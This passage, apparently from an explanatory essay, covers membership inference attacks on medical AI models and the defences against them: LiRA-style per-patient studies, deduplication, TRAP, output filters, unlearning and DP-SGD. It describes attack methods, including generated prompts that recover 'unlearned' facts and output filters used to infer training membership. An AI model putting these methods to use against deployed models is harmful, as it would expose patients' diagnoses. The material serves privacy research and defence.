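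Attack studies usually test one target model and average over all its records. Knolle and colleagues instead tested each record against many models, using LiRA's method of comparing models trained with and without it:

1. They trained 200 models on each dataset, each on a random half of the patients. All of a patient's records went into a model's training data or none did.
2. For each record, they collected the confidence of the models that had trained on it and of those that hadn't.
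3. They computed how well these two groups separate, assuming that each follows a bell curve:

AUC(x) = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

4. They gave each patient the highest score among that patient's records.

The symbols mean the same as in LiRA, and Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The result is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than one that wasn't. The invented note, with average losses of 2.0 and 2.4, would have an AUC of 0.92.

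In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly vulnerable even though average attack success, as usually measured, was close to guessing. Carlini and colleagues had warned that this could happen. Overfitting doesn't easily explain the result, because Knolle and colleagues took standard precautions against it and kept the version of each model that did best on unseen data.

An AUC of 0.95 or more has been called "near-perfect", but an AUC of 0.95 is well short of certainty. Suppose an attack's scores for a record follow one bell curve when the record was in the training data and another, equally wide, when it wasn't. With an AUC of 0.95, the attack detects the record's membership about 50% of the time at a false positive rate of 1%, and 22% of the time at 0.1%.

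### Larger models and weaker attackers

The number of highly vulnerable patients rose steeply with what Knolle and colleagues call model capacity. On the skin images, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more under the smallest network, which had about 1.5 million weights. The share of patients who reached that AUC was 1 in 10,000 for a larger network of the same type, 1 in 1,000 for a vision transformer (a newer and much larger design) and 1 in 10 for the same transformer with more detailed images.

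For these figures, Knolle and colleagues treated every image as a different patient because the dataset has no patient identifiers. The last and largest jump came from raising the image size from 64 by 64 pixels to 128 by 128, not from adding weights. To save compute, they used the same training settings for every model size, so better-tuned large models might leak less. On CheXpert, the number of vulnerable patients also rose with capacity, but the attacks were less successful overall.

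Most of these tests assume that the attacker has the patient's complete record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership isn't by itself a sign of a privacy risk, and that it would be far more worrying if it worked with much less information. Knolle and colleagues tested attacks with less information on two datasets. They kept only 20 of 64 features from the emergency records, such as age, sex, main complaints and pulse, and one of the twelve signals from the electrocardiograms, similar to what a smartwatch records. The attacks were generally weaker, but some patients still had high AUCs.

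They also attacked two public chest X-ray models, one trained on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR, with a third public model as the only reference. The attack involves no training, runs on an ordinary computer, and had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The non-members for each model were X-rays from the other model's hospital. A model usually does better on X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data, including ones it has never seen, so the attack may have partly detected which hospital an X-ray came from. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge this difference between members and non-members and argue that a real attacker would face it too.

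The study measured how well attacks work, not what they reveal. Membership in its own datasets would reveal fairly little, such as that a person once had a chest X-ray at Stanford's hospital. Knolle and colleagues say membership may be harmless when a model's training data comes from the general population. As a harmful case, they cite a published model that uses blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so membership reveals that a person had cancer. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle says the risk grows as the group in the training data becomes more specific.

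### Unequal risk

Knolle and colleagues compared the most exposed records, the 1% with the highest AUCs, with the full dataset. In the emergency data, records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, were 2.3 times as common in the top 1% as in the full dataset. Records of Black patients were 31% more common, and those of patients with cancer 18% more common.

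The largest differences were in the mammograms. Those with a finding that suggested cancer were almost 13 times as common in the top 1%, even though the models had learned only to estimate breast density and never received those findings.

Rarity explains part of this, because a record affects a model's prediction more when the training data contains few similar records. Across all comparisons, smaller groups tended to be over-represented among the most exposed records, but the correlation was only weak to moderate. The top 1% is also a relative measure, so in a dataset where few patients are highly vulnerable, many of those in the top 1% may face little risk.

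Medical image models can often predict a patient's race, sex or age from an X-ray, which might also make patients easier to single out. Askari and Golnari (2026) tested this possibility in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* by training sets of 200 small classifiers on top of existing image models. In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, how strongly a model encoded a patient's demographics had essentially no relation to how exposed the patient was. Removing most of the demographic information did not change the leakage.

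Leakage depended on the size of the classifier and how long it trained. With one image model, attacks reached an AUC of at least 0.9 for 1.4% of patients against the simplest classifier and 59.6% against a larger one trained for 30 passes, though the two classifiers had almost the same diagnostic performance. This result suggests that builders can sometimes avoid a lot of leakage with almost no loss of performance, although Knolle and colleagues conclude that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases.

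Askari and Golnari also found a problem with giving patients the highest score among their records. A patient with many X-rays has more chances of a high score, so having more images looks riskier than it is. The score measures the risk from an attacker who happens to have the patient's most exposed record. But chance doesn't explain the near-perfect scores, because when Askari and Golnari assigned membership at random, 99% of patients scored below about 0.61.

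The evidence on generative models is more limited, but it also suggests that risk is unequal. *MACE* (2020) trained an image generator on a dataset with some corrupted images and found that those images had a higher membership risk on average. A review, *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, reports that language models memorize rare and unique sequences much more often than common text. The hospital's most exposed patients are therefore likely to be those with unusual notes. Retraining without the exposed groups, as *MACE* suggests, would protect those patients from membership inference, but the model would learn nothing from their cases and might serve them worse.

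### Diagnostic errors without an attacker

The trace a record leaves in a model can harm the patient even when nobody attacks the model. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, studied patients who return to a hospital whose diagnostic model has trained on their earlier records. The new record resembles the old ones, so the model's prediction can shift towards the patient's earlier state of health. For example, if a patient whose old electrocardiograms were all normal returns with a heart attack, the model might underestimate the probability of a heart attack.

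The study trained models on patients' earlier records and kept the later ones for testing. It then compared predictions from 100 models that had trained on a given patient's earlier records with predictions from 100 that hadn't. For one type of model, a random forest trained on emergency records, the difference was statistically significant for 2.25% of later records. For two other types, the figures were 0.04% and 0.12%. Most shifts were small, but across the datasets some exceeded 70 percentage points, and a few appeared in records made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. In simulated use, the models became significantly worse at detecting conditions that were new to the patient.

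Hospitals can't easily exclude these patients, because removing names from the training data also removes the means of recognizing patients when they return. The patients seldom know that a particular model was trained on their data. These models were also classifiers, and the harm comes from memorization, not from anyone learning who was in the data. But this harm widens the second premise, because restricting access to a model would not prevent it.

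### Five conditions for a genuine threat

Jebreel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about membership attacks. They say that an attack is a genuine threat to privacy only if it meets five conditions at once:

1. **Sensitive disclosure.** The training data must allow the attacker to learn something sensitive with certainty. This requires data that covers a whole population, a confidential value that doesn't differ between records that look the same to the attacker, and an attacker with a plausible amount of prior knowledge.
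2. **No overfitting.** The target's accuracy on its training data is at most 10 percentage points higher than on unseen data.
3. **A competitive model.** The target's accuracy is within 5% of the best available, since nobody would deploy a much worse model.
4. **Reliability.** At least 95% of the records that the attack flags are members when only 10% of the candidates are.
5. **Feasible cost.** The attack takes less effort than training the target did.

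They applied the conditions to 13 well-known attacks on classifiers, which researchers had tested in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Where the papers gave enough information to judge, 27 of 37 targets were overfitted and 38 of 50 were not competitive. Only 16 of the 61 tests showed reliable inference, and eight of the 13 attacks needed too much computation. No attack met all of the last four conditions. One attack, on a classifier of handwritten digits, came close, but it needed 50 extra models and identified only one member.

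Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions and don't justify defences that make models less useful. They argue that in medicine even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences, especially for patients with rare diseases. They leave generative models to future work, partly because such models don't train on a single dataset whose properties anyone could check.

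Their survey shows that many researchers attacked unrealistically easy targets, but not that the attacks would fail on more realistic ones. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, using 256 reference models. Against an ordinary classifier of small images, LiRA identified 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Standard measures against overfitting reduced this to 2.7%, and briefly fine-tuning a pretrained model reduced it to 0.5%. Accuracy on unseen images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with the first change and to 97.0% with the second.

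Researchers often choose the threshold by looking at the target's own scores for known members and non-members, which a real attacker doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez more realistically took a very strict threshold from the reference models, but it let through more false positives than intended. If 10% of candidates were members, 91% of the records flagged for the model with the measures against overfitting were members, compared with 71% for the fine-tuned model.

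### A model trained only on HIV patients

The demand for data that covers a whole population is based on an argument that Jebreel and colleagues call the membership paradox. If the data covers only part of a population, the attacker can't be sure that the matching record belongs to the target, because someone else might share the same known details. If the data covers everyone, as a census does, the attacker already knows that the target is in it. The attack doesn't seem to reveal anything for certain in either case.

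This argument doesn't apply to the hospital's model. Everyone in its training data has HIV, so a confirmed member has HIV whether the hospital used all of the clinic's notes or one in ten. Incomplete data protects patients mainly when the attack finds no match. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient attends the clinic, and the hospital trained on half of the clinic's patients. An error-free attack would raise that chance to 100% if it found the patient in the training data, but lower it only to about 5% if it didn't.

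Even if a hospital trained a model on all its patients, an outsider still wouldn't know who they were. A census covers a population whose membership is public, but nobody outside the hospital has a list of its patients.

Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing someone's membership in data from a sensitive setting, such as an addiction treatment programme, can violate privacy by itself. They describe such data as having one confidential value that all members share, but their first condition makes no exception for this case.

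Their concern does apply to the hospital, but only if the outsider has a record that fits just one person. A complete clinical note usually does, unless it follows a common template, but a few facts such as age, sex and a headache don't. The condition should therefore be that the outsider's record is distinctive, rather than that the data is complete.

### Disputes over facts and standards

Further experiments could settle the factual part of the disagreement between the two groups. Jebreel and Sánchez found that pretraining a model on other data reduced leakage, but the transformer that exposed one skin image in ten was also pretrained. The difference may come from the training settings, since Jebreel and Sánchez fine-tuned for only five passes and used strong measures against overfitting. Nobody has yet run both groups' tests on the same medical models.

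Jebreel and Sánchez report, as Hayes and colleagues did for language models, that the records LiRA flags change a lot from one training run to the next. This conflicts less than it seems to with the other results, because patients can be at high risk without the attack flagging them in every run. For example, if each patient in a group has an AUC of 0.95, an attack might flag each of them in 22% of runs at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the runs are independent, only about one in eight of the patients flagged in at least one of two runs will be flagged in both.

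Such patients could also meet the reliability condition while most others don't. If 10% of candidates are members, an attack that identifies 22% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 96%, just above the required 95%. A review of average results would miss these patients. But if only one candidate in a thousand is a member, precision falls to about 18%, so Jebreel and colleagues are right that a high AUC alone doesn't make a membership flag believable.

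Other disagreements are about standards, so no experiment can settle them. Judging an attack by the compute it needs makes sense for a huge language model but is a poor test for a small medical classifier. Knolle and colleagues estimate that all of their experiments, with 200 models for each dataset and setting, would take around 900 hours on a single graphics processor.

How certain an attacker needs to be is also a matter of judgement. A precision of 95% leaves little room for plausible denial, which matters if the attacker accuses a patient publicly and the patient can respond. In *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, Knolle imagines an insurer learning that a former cancer patient's data is in a training dataset. The insurer raises the premium, and the patient may never find out why. An insurer could act on a moderate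 increase in probability, and the patient couldn't dispute an inference they didn't know about. Low precision would also extend the harm to people the attack wrongly flagged, who would pay higher premiums too.

The two groups also differ on whose risk should count. Jebreel and colleagues have a strong case that ordinary good training is often enough to protect the typical patient. But if a builder should protect every patient, a low average risk doesn't refute the findings of Knolle and colleagues.

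### Real attacks and known victims

The insurer is hypothetical, and a search found no documented membership attack on a deployed model with a known victim. The closest match is a 2026 entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients*. The entry refers to "actual privacy breaches", but the event it describes is the *Nature* study, in which researchers attacked models trained on datasets available for research.

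The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are none. A membership attack can consist of a single query that looks like normal use. Patients rarely know which models were trained on their records, so they would have little reason to suspect a model if someone learned their diagnosis.

Another, simpler explanation is that attackers usually have easier options. According to the press release, an attacker needs access to the model, their own models to compare it with, and the patient's record, perhaps from a cyberattack. Someone who has broken into a hospital's files can probably read the diagnosis there. Membership inference reveals something new only when the attacker's record leaves out the sensitive fact, as with a blood test from an outside laboratory, an electrocardiogram from a watch, or the outsider's note that never mentions HIV.

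## Partial fixes: filtering, deduplication, unlearning and limited access

The argument's third premise is that partial fixes, which lower leakage in tests but do not guarantee a limit on it, are not enough. These fixes include cleaning the data before training, adjusting the training itself, and restricting what users can see or ask afterwards.

These measures serve two goals. The first is to stop the model from reproducing passages of its training data verbatim. The second is to hide membership, so that the model behaves in nearly the same way whether or not a given record was in the data. A measure can achieve the first without the second, because an outsider who already has a patient's note needs only the model's loss on it to infer whether it was in the training data.

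### Removing identifiers

A hospital can delete names, dates of birth and phone numbers from its notes before training. This weakens attacks that start from a person's identity, such as the one by Ronaghi and colleagues, because a model can't link a name to a diagnosis if it never trained on the name.

Membership inference is still possible after de-identification, because the outsider can delete the same details from their copy of the note and test the rest. The words that expose a note may not be identifiers. They could describe a cancelled ferry, for example, which de-identification software would miss because it looks for names and dates.

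### Removing duplicates

Repetition makes a record much easier to detect, so many developers remove copies before training. They delete either repeated strings of 50 or more tokens or documents that closely resemble others. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that both methods reduced memorization about tenfold. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed the benefit for text that occurred up to about 100 times in the original data, but found none for text repeated more often, perhaps because the process missed some copies.

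Copies that differ by a few words often escape deduplication, and they also increase memorization. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) wrote 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens, hid ten copies of each in a public-domain book, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books. A membership attack on the passages had an AUC of 0.90 when the copies were identical, compared with 0.59 when each passage appeared only once. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens changed, the AUC was still 0.87, so the near-copies raised it about nine tenths as much as exact ones did. Even with about a third of the tokens changed, it was 0.68.

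Deduplication can miss near-copies, which are common in training data. Almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in the Pile had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens changed. If four changes are spread evenly, a search for repeated strings of 50 tokens typically misses the near-copy. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that near-copies with 10% of their text changed have 60% to 80% of an exact copy's effect on memorization. Clinical notes probably contain many near-copies, since doctors often start from a patient's last note and edit a few lines.

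Deduplication also does little for unusual records, which have no copies to remove. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared how well models predicted a text with and without having trained on it, which is close to what LiRA measures. Deduplication left the most strongly memorized examples mostly unaffected. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that removing duplicates barely changed LiRA's AUC, so deduplication is mainly a defence against extraction.

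Deduplication can create a new leak. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can add records to the training data. The attacker plants a distinctive copy of the target record. If the target is in the data, some deduplication methods delete both, so the attacker can infer whether the target was there by checking whether the model trained on the planted copy. This risk mainly affects models trained on public web pages.

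### Fewer passes and regularization

Builders can also stop training early, when the loss on held-out data stops falling, or use regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, measured how well such methods protect sensitive details in fine-tuning data, such as phone numbers in student essays. Memorization kept rising until training had run about ten times as long as early stopping would have allowed, so stopping early avoided much of it. Lower learning rates and larger datasets helped too.

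But early stopping relies on the average loss, which mostly reflects ordinary records. In one experiment, the answer to 1% of the 2,000 training examples was a random number that did not appear in the accompanying text, so the model could only memorize it. When the model trained on these examples alone, early stopping ended training after one pass. When they were mixed with ordinary examples, the average loss kept improving for several more passes, during which the model memorized the random numbers. A hospital's model could likewise keep improving on routine notes while it memorized the details of unusual ones.

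Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that a broad set of standard regularizers barely reduced memorization of the sensitive details. Jebreel and Sánchez had more success with their measures against overfitting, but they averaged their result over all the images. They also started from a model without those measures, whereas Ustaomeroglu and colleagues started from models already trained with early stopping.

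### TRAP

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' own method, TRAP, came out in September 2026. It uses the comparison behind reference-model attacks as a training rule:

1. The builder splits the fine-tuning data at random into two halves.
2. The builder trains a reference model on one half in the ordinary way.
3. The builder trains the model intended for release on the other half, with a penalty on every token that it predicts better than the reference model does by more than a set margin.

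The training loss for a token is

−log p(xₜ) + w · max(0, log p(xₜ) − log p_ref(xₜ) − ε)

where p and p_ref are the probabilities that the two models give the token after the preceding text, w is the weight of the penalty, and ε is the margin, normally zero. Above the margin, a weight of 1 exactly cancels the ordinary push to raise the token's probability, and a larger weight reverses it.

Nobody has to mark which tokens are sensitive. Both halves of the hospital's notes contain the clinic's drug names, so both models learn them and the penalty stays small. Only one half mentions the cancelled ferry, so the penalty starts as soon as the model predicts "ferry" better than the reference model.

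One test used clinical cases, each with an invented patient identifier. The researchers trained models to give the diagnosis, then tested them with only the identifier, so that a correct answer had to come from memory. TRAP removed most of the memorization with little drop in performance, and a heavier penalty reduced memorization to the level of an untrained model. Differential privacy reached that level only when most of the improvement from fine-tuning was lost. In the experiment with random numbers, TRAP came close to the same level while raising the loss by only a few thousandths.

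TRAP has no proof to support it, and the released model learns from only half the data. The random-number experiment used just 20 secrets, too few to rank methods that all did well. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also did not test an attacker who trains their own reference models, as in LiRA. Their tests scored short sensitive details, but the outsider can combine weak evidence from every token in a note.

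### Hiding probabilities and limiting queries

Other measures leave the model alone and restrict what attackers can see. HAMP, a defence for image classifiers, replaces the model's confidence values with random ones that preserve only the ranking of the possible labels. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found that the LiRA attack caught only 2.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% when HAMP was used. When they ignored the confidence values and instead checked whether the model still labelled 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each image correctly, they caught almost three times as many members.

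Hiding token probabilities in text models has a similar effect. In *Leaky Students*, it roughly halved the share of members that the attack identified, and the text-only attack needed at least about 4,000 queries per record. This restriction works best combined with a query limit. If the hospital hid token probabilities and allowed 100 queries a day per account, an attacker with one account would need at least about 40 days to test a single note. If it revealed them, the limit would hardly matter, because EZ-MIA needs only one run of the record through the hospital's model.

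Some services also compare queries from different users to detect attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this filtering to learn what other users asked, so a defence of the training data can expose the model's users.

### Filtering outputs

An output filter blocks a model's output if it matches training text. This makes extraction harder but can make membership inference easier, because whether the filter blocks an output depends directly on what is in the training data.

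If the outsider asks the hospital's model to repeat the patient's note and a filter blocks the answer, the outsider learns that the note was in the training data, and therefore learns the diagnosis. Without the filter, a successful repetition wouldn't reveal this, because a model can copy text from its prompt. Debenedetti and colleagues exploited filters of this kind to achieve near-perfect membership inference. They used the method to find the exact cutoff date of the training data behind GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They also showed that a filter can reveal secret keys from the training data that the model never memorized.

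A filter that blocks a general pattern, such as anything that looks like a phone number, avoids this problem because it doesn't consult the training data, but it stops only details with a recognizable form. Exact-match filters also miss near-copies. *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data*, a beSpacific repost of an Ars Technica report, describes how users can get such copies of bestselling novels from leading companies' models.

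### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if some data had not been used. When a patient withdraws consent, a hospital might use unlearning because it costs less than retraining the model without that patient's notes. If unlearning worked perfectly, it would prevent both extraction and membership inference for the removed data.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested how well unlearning works in practice. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They then applied four unlearning methods to make it forget two of the authors, and had another model write and revise prompts to recover the answers to 40 questions about those two.

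The table compares Forget Quality with the share of attack responses that counted as recovering an answer. Forget Quality is a standard score for how closely an unlearned model resembles one that never trained on the forgotten data, and the best possible score is 1.

| Method | Forget Quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
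| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

NPO and SimNPO train the model away from the old answers, AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives, and RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the forgotten text. The method with the highest recovery rate, 84.3%, also had the worst standard score, but SimNPO did little better under attack despite an almost perfect score. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

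The recovery rates may be too high. An answer counted as recovered if an automated judge scored it above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher checked ten responses by hand and found that the judge had scored three wrongly, including two false answers counted as recoveries. Gupta and colleagues also give no recovery rate for a model that never trained on the authors, so it is unclear how many answers a model could guess. Their main example is that an author called Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from his name. Other recovered facts, such as his winning the Prix Goncourt, would be much harder to guess. The study therefore shows that some facts survived unlearning, but it does not establish that three quarters of them did.

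Other studies found that facts survived unlearning. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) used the same kind of questions, but first gave the model some of the forgotten material in conversation. The model unlearned with SimNPO then gave answers that overlapped with the true ones slightly more than the original model's had, though the paper's own unlearning method leaked less. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more than direct ones. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes removing the related facts from which a model could work out the forgotten one.

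An attacker who has the weights can also train the model further, which can bring forgotten facts back. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tested this by training an unlearned model on text that named one book by each forgotten author, then checking whether it would name the others. A model that had never trained on those authors could name none of the other books after the same training, so facts that come back must have remained in the unlearned model's weights.

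Unlearning can also fail to hide membership by going too far. If the hospital's model predicts a forgotten note much worse than notes it never trained on, the note stands out again. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by looking for unusually poor predictions instead of unusually good ones. Gupta and colleagues scored their models on a membership measure for which zero is ideal. SimNPO scored 4.28, NPO 29.43 and RMU −29.93.

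### Why defences look better than they are

The HAMP defence looked stronger than it was because the usual attack was not designed to get around it. Aerni and colleagues found that researchers also make defences look good by averaging the attack's success over all the records in a dataset. Even a defence that published whether one particular patient was in the training data would pass such a test, if it protected the other patients and the test included enough of them.

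Real models show a milder version of this problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 classifiers trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, to measure the risk to each image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the LiRA attack identified 4% of members on average, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images tended to be mislabelled or odd, such as a boat on land.

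Few researchers can train thousands of models to test a defence, so Aerni and colleagues trained only 64 per defence and planted 500 canaries, records designed to be as vulnerable as the most exposed real ones. Attacks on five defences detected canaries at between 2 and more than 50 times the rate for random images. One defence, which trained its final model only on synthetic images, had looked the most private on average. The attack detected 72.2% of its canaries, and only one other defence did worse.

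In this comparison, DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, gave the best protection, with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. It leaked at least 5.5 times less than the other defences with similar accuracy. DP-SGD did less well on text in a random-number experiment by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, where its weakest setting leaked as much as low-rank adaptation at its highest rank. Aerni and colleagues tested only one collection of images, so it is unclear which result is more typical. They advise testing rare records and designing an attack against the specific defence, but TRAP's tests do only the first.

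### When a partial fix is enough

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant, thinks partial fixes keep failing because nobody can secure a system against clever attackers without understanding how it works, and nobody understands how AI models work. In *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, he describes a cycle in which researchers discover a leak, someone invents a fix, companies deploy it, and a PhD student breaks it. His examples of such fixes include removing identifiers, deduplication, regularization and output filters. He concedes that they reduce accidents in normal operation, but says that at best they make attacks "marginally more difficult".

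The histories of HAMP, output filters and unlearning fit this account. But some measures achieve more than "marginally" suggests. Hiding probabilities and limiting queries can turn a one-query attack into one that takes weeks, and these measures require very little from the builder.

Defenders of partial fixes can also reply that these fixes need only make an attack take more effort than it is worth. Aerni and colleagues acknowledge that computer security practitioners often work without proofs. The AES cipher, which protects much of the world's data, has no proof of security, unlike some much slower schemes whose proofs rest on a well-studied mathematical problem. But people trust AES because it has survived years of public attempts to break it, and few defences against membership inference have faced similar testing.

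The reply is convincing when the builder controls access and a leak would do little harm. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on complaints about late parcels and offers it through a service that returns only text and limits queries. An attacker would need weeks to learn that someone had complained about a parcel. If a faster attack appeared, the shop could tighten the limit or withdraw the model. A hospital that lets only its own staff use its model also gains a lot from controlling access, but a leak would do much more harm.

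Releasing the weights removes most of this protection. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can read its token probabilities, ignore the query limit and switch off the output filter. Deduplication, early stopping and TRAP still help because they shaped the weights, but the developer can't strengthen them later.

The case for partial fixes also fails for the most exposed people, even when access is limited. Deduplication and early stopping help least with unusual records, so a hospital could halve its model's average leakage and leave a patient with an unusual record almost as exposed as before. To check for this, the hospital would have to plant records like its most unusual ones in the training data and attack the model with a method designed for its own defences. Even then, a good result would apply only to the attacks it had tried.

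## Differential privacy and the limit it sets on attackers

Differential privacy limits how much a single record can affect the result of training, which leaves an attacker little to detect. It therefore limits how well any attack can work, including attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas a partial fix that withstands one attack may fail against the next.

### The definition

An old survey method shows the basic idea. Suppose a clinic wants to know what share of its patients have shared needles, and asks each patient to flip a coin in private. A patient who gets heads answers truthfully. A patient who gets tails flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Patients who have shared needles then say yes three quarters of the time, and the others say yes a quarter of the time. A yes is only three times as likely from the first group as from the second, so it proves little about any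 one patient. The clinic can still estimate the overall share because it knows how the coins distort the answers.

In 2006, Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy, which applies the same idea to any computation on data. For the hospital in the running example, it compares two possible training runs, one with a patient's note in the data and one without it. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many different models. The training procedure is differentially private if no set of possible models is much more likely in one run than in the other.

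Formally, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set R of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the largest ratio between the two probabilities. If epsilon is 0, the ratio is 1 and the record has no effect. The limit is 2.7 for an epsilon of 1, 7.4 for 2 and nearly 3,000 for 8. The ratio in the survey was 3, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.1.

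Delta (δ) is an allowance for rare failures. A procedure that published each note with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise ignored the notes, would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of one in a million. With 10,000 notes and a delta of 1 in 10,000, such a procedure would publish one note per run on average. Delta therefore has to be smaller for larger datasets, and builders typically choose a value below one divided by the number of records, as Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) note in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*.

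Some versions of the definition compare datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one record, while others compare datasets in which one record has been replaced. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an add-or-remove guarantee implies a replacement guarantee with twice the epsilon. Two builders who report the same epsilon may therefore offer different protection if they use different versions.

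Differential privacy is a guarantee about the training procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting a finished model. It holds whatever people later do with the model, as long as they don't use the original notes again, so the hospital could release the weights or answer unlimited queries without increasing epsilon.

### DP-SGD step by step

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method of adjusting a model's weights in many small updates. DP-SGD limits each record's influence on every update and hides what remains under random noise:

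1. The software picks a random batch of records.
2. It computes a gradient for each record separately. The gradient lists how the record's loss would change with each weight, so it shows which way the record would push the model.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a set limit C, the software shrinks it to length C without changing its direction.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
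5. It adds random noise from a bell curve to every number in the sum. The standard deviation of the noise is σ · C, where the builder chooses σ.
6. It divides the result by the batch size and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, which tends to lower the loss.
7. It adds the privacy loss from this update to a running total, and stops training before the total exceeds the chosen epsilon and delta.

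In one formula, the update is

w ← w − (η / B) · (Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + z)

where w stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, B for the batch size, gᵢ for the gradient of record i and z for the noise.

Suppose the hospital's model had only two weights, currently 0.50 and −0.20. The batch has four notes, C and σ are both 1, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Note | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
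|---|---|---|---|
| Routine note 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Routine note 2 | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.50 | (0.5, 0.0) |
| Routine note 3 | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.63 | (−0.2, 0.6) |
| Note with the cancelled ferry | (3.0, 4.0) | 5.00 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (1.2, 1.8). If the noise is (−0.8, 0.6), the noisy sum is (0.4, 2.4), and dividing by four gives (0.1, 0.6). The weights fall by a tenth of that, to 0.49 and −0.26.

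Clipping prevents the unusual note from supplying most of the sum. Removing the note now moves the sum by a distance of 1, which is no more than the typical size of the noise in each direction. Someone who saw the noisy sum could not tell with any confidence whether the note was in the batch. The noise badly distorts the sum for this tiny batch, but in a batch of thousands, the patterns that notes share add up while the noise stays the same size.

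Every update leaks a little, so the builder needs to calculate the total. The simplest method adds up the epsilons, so 1,000 updates with an epsilon of 0.01 each give a total of 10. Better methods rely on any one record being absent from most batches and on large leaks from many updates rarely coinciding.

The value of epsilon depends greatly on the method used to calculate it. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, applied three methods to the same training run. Two older methods gave epsilons of 8,421 and 37,722, while a newer one, Rényi differential privacy, gave 10. The model's actual leakage was the same in all three cases. Epsilon is therefore the best limit that someone has proved, and a high value may partly reflect a crude calculation.

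### The limit on membership attacks

The limit on attackers follows almost directly from the definition. Take any membership attack on the patient's note, and let R be the set of all models for which the attack would flag the note. If the note is in the training data, the probability of getting a model in R is the attack's true positive rate. If the note isn't in the data, that probability is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

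TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The limit holds for any attack, even if the attacker has the weights, unlimited computing power and a copy of every other note. It also applies to each record separately, so it covers the patient with the most unusual note as well as the average patient.

Under differential privacy with an epsilon of 2 and a negligible delta, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can identify at most 7.4% of members. Ilić and colleagues identified 99% of members at that false positive rate in a Llama-2 model fully fine-tuned without private training.

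A similar limit applies to what the attacker can come to believe. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives it for a delta of zero. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the attack ≤ e^ε · odds before the attack

If the outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the note is a member, the odds are 1 to 9. An epsilon of 2 lets them rise to at most 7.4 to 9, a probability of 45%. In the invented example used to explain LiRA, the evidence multiplied the odds by 2.7, the most that an epsilon of 1 permits.

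The table shows both limits for a range of epsilons, with a negligible delta.

| Epsilon | Most members found at 1% false positives | Highest probability from a 10% prior | Highest probability from a 0.1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 11% | 0.11% |
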